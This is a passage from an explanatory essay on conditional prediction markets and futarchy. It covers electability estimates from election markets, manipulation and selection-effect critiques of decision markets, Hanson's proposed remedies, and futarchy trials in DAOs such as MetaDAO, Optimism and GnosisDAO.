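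Suppose, with invented prices, that P1 is 15 cents, P2 is 6 cents, P3 is 10 cents, P4 is 3 cents and P5 is 8.25 cents. The ordinary conditional forecast is 8.25 divided by 15, or 55%. A scandal would raise Edwards's chance of the nomination from 15% to 60%, a gain of 45 points. It would also raise the expected payout of the vote-share contract from 8.25 to 30 cents, a gain of 21.75 cents. Dividing 21.75 by 45 gives 48.3%, his expected vote share in the scenarios where he wins the nomination only because of the scandal. Those scenarios are much closer to what a party would get by choosing him, since he does not need an exceptional campaign to become the nominee in them.

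The method needs very accurate prices. If P4 were 3.5 cents instead of 3, the estimate would rise from 48.3% to 59.4%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz recognised that small price changes could have large effects, which would also reward manipulators. They wondered whether anyone would want to trade these contracts, and whether traders could price such unlikely combinations of events.

The scandal might also fail as an instrument. A scandal about a senior Democrat might make voters think less of all Democrats, and Edwards would then do worse in November for a reason unrelated to his own appeal. A small scandal might help Edwards to the nomination only if he was already campaigning well, so an estimate based on it could still overstate his appeal.

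Powell's withdrawal in November 1995 comes closest to such an event in Berg and Rietz's data. Dividing the rise in Clinton's price by the fall in Powell's would give a rough estimate of how much Powell's candidacy would have hurt Clinton, compared with whoever else the Republicans might have chosen.

But Powell made the decision himself. If he stayed out because he had no appetite for campaigning, he might also have campaigned badly, so traders learned something about him as a candidate from the same decision that removed him from the race. A proper instrument would have kept him out for a reason unrelated to his strengths. Another problem is that the previous day's elections may also have helped Clinton.

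His withdrawal would work better as an instrument for Dole. It presumably raised Dole's chance of the nomination, and it gave voters no new reason to like or dislike Dole. But the IEM had no conditional contracts on Dole until three months later, so there are no prices from which to calculate the estimate.

### Nomination markets since 2004

Analysts of later races often combined two ordinary markets instead of using conditional contracts. A major-party candidate is very unlikely to become president without the party's nomination, so dividing the candidate's chance of winning the presidency by the chance of winning the nomination gives the chance of victory if nominated. This measure, usually called electability, has the same selection problem as the Iowa pairs, although it is a probability of winning and they gave an expected vote share.

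In February 2008 prices on the exchange Intrade implied that Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama were almost equally electable. Peter (2008), in *Electability of Clinton, Obama*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found this surprising because other evidence suggested that Obama had more support among independents and Republicans. He traded a little to move the prices in Obama's favour. Such markets depend on traders correcting apparent mistakes, but to an outsider his trades would look the same as an attempt to promote Obama.

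Malhotra and Snowberg (2008), in *The 2008 Presidential Primaries through the Lens of Prediction Markets*, used electability to test whether a long primary campaign damages the eventual nominee, and found little effect. In *Studying the 2008 primaries with prediction markets* (Harvard IQSS, 2009), Andy Eggers questioned how much this proved. Most primaries did not change how long people expected the contest to last, so they could not show the effect of a longer one. The best test was the day of the Ohio and Texas primaries in March, when the contest suddenly looked likely to continue and Obama's electability fell by three points. But the Ohio result was also evidence about whether he could carry the state in November, and Eggers saw no easy way to separate that effect from the effect of a longer contest.

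Hassett and Hartley applied Berg and Rietz's regression method to the 2016 race in *Statistically measuring 2016 presidential candidate electability*. Using prices from the betting exchange Betfair, they estimated how much each candidate's chance of becoming president changed when the chance of nomination changed. They interpreted a larger change as a sign that the candidate was more electable. But a strong debate can improve a candidate's prospects in both contests, and the estimated effect of nomination would then include some of the effect of the debate.

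In the summer of 2024, after President Joe Biden's poor debate against Donald Trump, Democrats had to decide whether to replace him, which was almost exactly the kind of choice that Berg and Rietz had in mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden*, the blogger Scott Alexander combined forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold, PredictIt and Polymarket from 1 July. Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to have the same chance of winning as Biden, or a slightly better one. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, or a generic Democrat, appeared to improve the party's chances by 10 to 15 percentage points. The only post-debate poll Alexander could find showed no advantage for any alternative.

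Some of these forecasts came from direct questions about a candidate's chances if nominated, and others from dividing one price by another. Alexander gave more weight to the direct questions because the division was unreliable for unlikely nominees. Biden would be more likely to stay in the race if he recovered from the debate, so the markets should overstate his chances, though Alexander thought only by a point or two. He expected this selection effect to be smaller for the other candidates.

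The arithmetic of the Edwards case suggests the opposite. Traders gave Biden about a 75% chance of remaining the nominee, so his forecast covered most scenarios. Newsom's covered very few, and in many of those he would first have had to show that he was a stronger candidate than Harris. Selection could produce Newsom's apparent advantage.

Biden withdrew on 21 July. The next day Trump's chance of winning was 65% on Polymarket, about one point lower than before. On PredictIt his price had fallen from 64% to 60% over the weekend, according to Fortune's *Trump's chances dip slightly on Polymarket, Cooper favored as Harris's VP pick* (2024). Three days before the withdrawal, traders had put its chance at almost 90%, as Fortune (2024) later reported. If the announcement raised that chance by only ten points, a one-point fall in Trump's price implies that replacing Biden lowered Trump's chance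 of winning by 10 points, and a four-point fall implies 40. That range is too wide to show much about how good the decision was.

Opinions of Harris also changed a great deal once she was the candidate. On 11 July, Polymarket prices put her chances at 42% for the nomination and 15% for the presidency, according to CoinDesk's *Biden Overtakes VP Harris as Likeliest Dem Nominee on Polymarket* (2024). Together, these imply a 36% chance of winning if nominated. By 15 August Trump's price had dropped below 45 cents, and a week later he led again, 52% to 46%. Trump won in November, but the result could not show whether Biden or Newsom would have done better than Harris.

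## From advice to binding decisions: futarchy and its critics

In 2024, Democrats could consult the market forecasts for Harris and Newsom without having to follow them. Under futarchy, a rule would have required them to choose according to the market prices. Robin Hanson drafted this proposal in 2000 and published it in 2013 as *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*

Robin Hanson designed futarchy for governments. Voters would elect representatives, who would define national welfare (as an improved version of GDP, for example) and oversee its measurement. Speculators would trade contracts on future welfare, some conditional on a proposed policy passing and others on its failing. If forecast welfare was clearly higher with the policy than without it, the policy would become law. A government could also use the markets only to veto bills, not to pass them.

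Hanson argued that anyone who recommends policies because regressions link them to higher GDP should be willing to endorse similar advice from markets. That is a low standard, because the regression of share prices on Bush's chances of re-election in 2004 greatly overstated the effect of his winning.

Futarchy did not grow out of the Iowa research. Berg and Rietz borrowed the idea of a decision market from Hanson and published three years after Hanson's first draft of the futarchy paper. A later draft of that paper cites Berg and Rietz for a 2002 finding that election markets had beaten national polls 451 times out of 596. For conditional prices it cites Hanson's own article, although the Iowa exchange had already tried the paper's example, a party looking for the nominee most likely to win. Berg and Rietz came closest to futarchy when they suggested replacing primaries with a market.

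### Why a trader might mislead

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader earns money by moving a wrong price towards the truth. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this incentive can fail when prices determine which option is chosen and only trades on that option pay out.

Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A's price is 0.80, which is correct. Project B's price is 0.30, but one trader knows that its true chance is 0.70. The market pays by a quadratic score, which rewards traders for reducing the forecast's squared error.

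Moving B to 0.70 would reduce the expected squared error by 0.4², or 0.16. But the company would still choose A and cancel the trades on B, so the trader would earn nothing. If the trader moves B to 0.81 instead, the company chooses B, and the trader's expected reward is 0.16 minus 0.0121 (0.11², the penalty for overshooting), or about 0.148. The company then has a 70% chance of success when it could have had 80%.

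The trader can do slightly better by being honest about B and lying about A. With B at 0.70 and A at 0.69, the company chooses B, pays the trader the full 0.16 and cancels the false trade on A. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes the same trick in a hiring decision, and says it is possible because some markets are voided and prices influence which ones. Both conditions also hold for advisory markets if decision makers usually follow the prices.

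The trick works best for whoever trades last, because otherwise another trader could move A back to 0.80, get A chosen and earn 0.0121 for the correction. Competition therefore gives some protection, but restoring the right decision earns much less than spoiling it.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring formula makes honest forecasting the best strategy when the decision maker always takes the option with the highest forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), extended the result to every rule that can leave an option with no chance of selection. Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen at random and to divide the payoffs by that chance.

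If the company follows the higher forecast 95% of the time and takes the other project 5% of the time, a trader who honestly moves B to 0.70 has only a 5% chance of being paid. But the company multiplies that payoff by 20, so the expected reward is again 0.16. Moving B to 0.81 still earns only 0.148. Lying about A no longer helps, because the company might choose A and score the false forecast.

The remedy requires the company to sometimes choose the worse project on purpose, which in this example lowers its average chance of success from 80% to 79.5%. The company also needs much more money in reserve. Without scaling, the honest trader wins 0.40 if B succeeds and loses 0.40 if it fails. Scaling raises both amounts to 8, and would raise them to 40 if B had only a 1% chance of selection. As that chance approaches zero, the company's possible loss grows without limit.

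Chen and colleagues doubted that decision makers would honor a random draw. A manager who has just learned that one developer is faster will not want to hire the slower one because of a draw, and traders who expect the manager to ignore it regain the incentives it was meant to remove. A political party would have to promise to occasionally nominate someone by lot. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, later showed how to run such a system with ordinary tradable contracts instead of scores. Their version has the same expected payoffs but does not make the promise easier to believe.

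### The dispute over cause

Honest traders can still produce misleading prices because of the selection effect. Suppose option A is worth 50, while option B is worth either 30 or 60, with equal chances. News will reveal B's value before the decision makers choose. They will choose B only if it is worth 60, and otherwise the exchange will refund all trades on it. Traders should therefore pay 60 for B from the start, although its average value is 45. Someone who took the early prices as advice and committed to B immediately would expect 60 but get 45 on average, less than the 50 they would have got from A.

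Berg and Rietz read the early 1996 prices this way, but Republicans who switched to Forbes in February would also have been taking a chance on the cases that the forecast for him did not cover.

Anders_H (2015) made the general point in a LessWrong post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using an invented election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. In two of seven equally likely futures, North Korea attacks an American city whoever is president, so the risk is 2 in 7 under either candidate. Clinton happens to win in three of the futures and Bush in the other four, and each group includes one attack. Conditional prices would therefore put the risk at 1 in 3 under Clinton and 1 in 4 under Bush, and voters who followed them would elect Bush without reducing the risk.

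In the story, North Korea attacks only if its leader survives a rebellion. A reader pointed out that if everyone knew the rebellion's result before trading, the conditional prices would be the same for both candidates. The bias appears only when relevant news arrives between trading and the decision. Anders_H thought a binding rule would solve the problem in theory, because if prices alone determine who becomes president, no outside event can influence both the choice and the risk of attack.

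The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight rejected that solution in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025), using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and refund all trades on the other coin. A buyer should pay more for B, even though A is slightly more likely to land heads, because other traders may find out which way B lands. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

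Dynomight also argued that no payout formula could fix this as long as the exchange refunds everyone whenever the final price is too low. Two traders might both give an option a 50% chance of being chosen, and an 80% chance of success if it is. If the price ends too low for the option to be chosen, one thinks it would have had a 60% chance of success, and the other thinks 20%. Their overall estimates are 70% and 50%, but they disagree only about cases that end in a refund. Every such contract is therefore worth the same to both, so no price can reflect their disagreement.

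The argument is sound and closely related to the proof by Chen and colleagues, since both concern outcomes that nobody will observe. The argument does not apply if the option has some chance of being chosen despite a low price. Dynomight accepted that such fixes exist but stressed that each has drawbacks.

A commenter on the post replied that the bias distorts the prices of unlikely options more than it distorts the final choice. Overpaying for B is safe only while a refund is likely. If the market is about to close and nobody has learned anything about the coin, someone who paid 90 cents will end up with a contract worth 59 cents on average, and should sell.

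Bolton Bailey then ran a real market on the two coins and, 24 hours before trading closed, announced what kind of coin B was. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders had priced B far above A until then, although they knew that A had the better odds. The early prices would have been bad advice in this test, but the closing prices were correct, and a binding decision based on them would have been right.

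Dynomight answered with a version in which even the closing prices can be wrong. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1 they close the market, if it is 2 they reveal the type of coin B, and otherwise they do nothing, so the market is as likely to close before the reveal as after it. In 200 such markets, about 100 would close before the reveal, and the organisers would flip B in all of them, giving 59 heads. In the other 100, they would flip B only in the 59 cases where it always lands heads. That makes 118 heads in 159 flips, so a fair early price for B is about 74 cents. A's fair price is 60 cents, so if the market closes before the reveal, the organisers will flip B even though A is the better coin.

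### Hanson's remedies and the answers to them

Hanson agreed that the prices in both coin examples were badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He blamed the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. He advised against using that order.

One of his remedies is to announce the timing of a decision shortly before making it, so that little can happen between the last trades and the choice. Suppose option A is worth 50, and news will reveal whether option B is worth 30 or 60, with equal odds. If the decision comes before the news, B's price is 45 and A wins, which is the better option given what is known. If the market stays open until after the news, B's price is 30 or 60, and the better option wins again.

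When nobody knows the right moment to decide, Hanson would add waiting as an option. In the same example, the price for waiting would be 55, the average of 60 (if the news favours B) and 50 (if it does not and the decision makers take A). The prices for A and B would be 50 and 45, so the decision makers would wait.

He would also allow trading by people who know the decision makers' private information. One of Dynomight's examples shows why. Suppose Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, might fire Elon Musk, and traders have heard a rumour that she wants to ruin him. They may expect Tesla's shares to fall if she fires him, because the firing would confirm the rumour and she might go on to harm the company. The forecast for firing him would then be low even if a new chief executive would do better. If people who knew her intentions could trade beforehand, the firing would reveal nothing new. But Denholm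 could also bet on one outcome and then make whichever decision wins her the bet.

Hanson's other remedy is to make some decisions at random, which raises the problem of cost again. Suppose bets stand only in the 1% of cases decided at random. A trader who spots a ten-cent error can then expect to earn a tenth of a cent by correcting it, and must tie up money in the meantime. A company that wants the decision to go its way can keep up a false price cheaply, because it usually gets its money back. Scaling up the payoffs would restore the reward for correcting errors, but traders would have to deposit much more money.

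Some critics add that traders can create a selection effect without any outside news. Suppose they all believe that a government would approve a huge, wasteful monument only in a strong economy. They will pay more for welfare contracts that depend on approval than for those that depend on rejection, so the monument will pass. A trader who saw the mistake could buy enough rejection contracts to defeat the monument, then profit when welfare turned out higher than their price had implied. Because this would take a lot of money and confidence about the economy, the objection is strongest where traders have little money and are uncertain, which is also where combining their information would help most.

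The critics are right that a binding rule does not turn conditional forecasts into estimates of cause and effect, but decision makers can shrink the bias, as Hanson argues, by controlling when they decide. Such control was hardly possible in 1996, when millions of primary voters made the decision on different days over several months, with news arriving throughout.

### Futarchy in use

Most organisations that decide by conditional markets are DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), which keep their funds on a blockchain and usually let the owners of a digital token vote on how to spend them. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a report by the digital-asset investment firm Galaxy, says that such markets governed a total of $50.5 million across 22 DAOs in October 2026. These figures show that people use the method, but they don't show whether it leads to better decisions.

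MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, has a typical design. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut the rewards a DAO pays to users by 70%. MetaDAO opens one market on the value of the DAO's token if the proposal passes and another on its value if the proposal fails. The proposal passes if the price in the first market is higher by a set margin, here 3%.

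In 2025, Optimism, a blockchain network that gives grants to software projects, ran a futarchy trial. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, conditional markets and the network's Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22, and each winner was to get 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The goal was to increase the value of assets held in the projects on Optimism's family of networks over 84 days. After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 people traded with play money.

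The markets' picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. The markets and the council shared two of their five picks, so the comparison depends on three projects on each side. Most of the gap came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The markets picked the two best performers and the worst one.

The prices were poor forecasts. They implied total growth of about $239 million for the five winners, but the actual figure was about $31 million. Optimism suggested that traders had no reason to avoid inflated forecasts because they had no real money at risk, and that projects may have tried to raise their own forecasts to win a grant.

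A council member objected that the council had been a poor comparison group because it had seen little more than "names on a spreadsheet", and thought a random selection would have been better. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

The trial also did not show that the grants caused any growth. In a follow-up to its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, Optimism compared projects just above and just below the grant cutoff. The forecasts for the fifth and sixth projects were almost identical, at about $41.2 million, but only the fifth received a grant. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for earlier growth.

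The question put to traders may have contributed. They had to estimate how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one, so a project that was already growing fast could win even if the grant made no difference. Hanson's design compares forecasts with and without a policy for this reason.

GnosisDAO leaves the final decision to its voters. Its members approved a nine-month advisory pilot, which kas.eth proposed in *GIP-145*, with $100,000 of temporary funding for the markets. Voters see a forecast of how each proposal would affect the price of the DAO's token, and can use or ignore the forecast.

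### The case for a gatekeeper

Binding markets also attract proposals written to exploit them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026), a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes five ways to get a harmful proposal approved by a DAO that bases its decisions on its token's price.

In one example, a consulting company asks for $1 million for work the DAO doesn't need. Traders think the DAO's token would be worth 98 cents if the payment goes ahead and $1 if it does not. A proposal needs a 2% lead to pass, so the company must hold the price in the "pass" market at $1.02, and it overpays by 4 cents on every token it buys there. If other traders sell it 10 million tokens, the company loses $400,000 on them and gains $1 million from the payment. If they sell enough to defeat the proposal, the trades are void and the company loses almost nothing.

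A proposer can also create a selection effect on purpose. Suppose a $600,000 advertising campaign has a 20% chance of including a valuable partnership. The campaign is worth $1.2 million to the DAO with the partnership and $100,000 without it, so on average the DAO would lose $280,000. If news about the partnership is due before the market closes, traders will price the campaign mainly on the cases where the news is good, because it is likely to pass only then. Hanson advises against having such news arrive before the close, but that advice is hard to follow when the proposer controls the timing.

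Another attack works even when every price is accurate. A firm that supports trading in the DAO's token demands a $500,000 renewal of a contract worth $100,000 and threatens to leave if refused. Because of the threat, the token's expected value is 96.5 cents if the renewal proposal fails and 99 cents if it passes, so the proposal passes. On that occasion, paying is better than losing the firm's support, but a DAO that always pays will invite more threats.

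The post recommends human reviewers who can reject threats, vague proposals and contracts with loopholes before trading starts. These reviewers would hold much of the power that futarchy was supposed to give to markets, and could let their own bad proposals through while blocking everyone else's.

A commenter thought the danger was more theoretical than practical. If a DAO approved a payment that wasted 1 or 2% of its value, he would expect it to approve others, so he would value its token 5 to 10% lower. Selling at that price would make such a proposal much harder to pass. The post's author replied that the same rule applies to each proposal separately, so one wasteful payment need not cause another. If approval only shows that the DAO was already easy to exploit, the lower price is itself a selection effect, though here it would help block a bad proposal.
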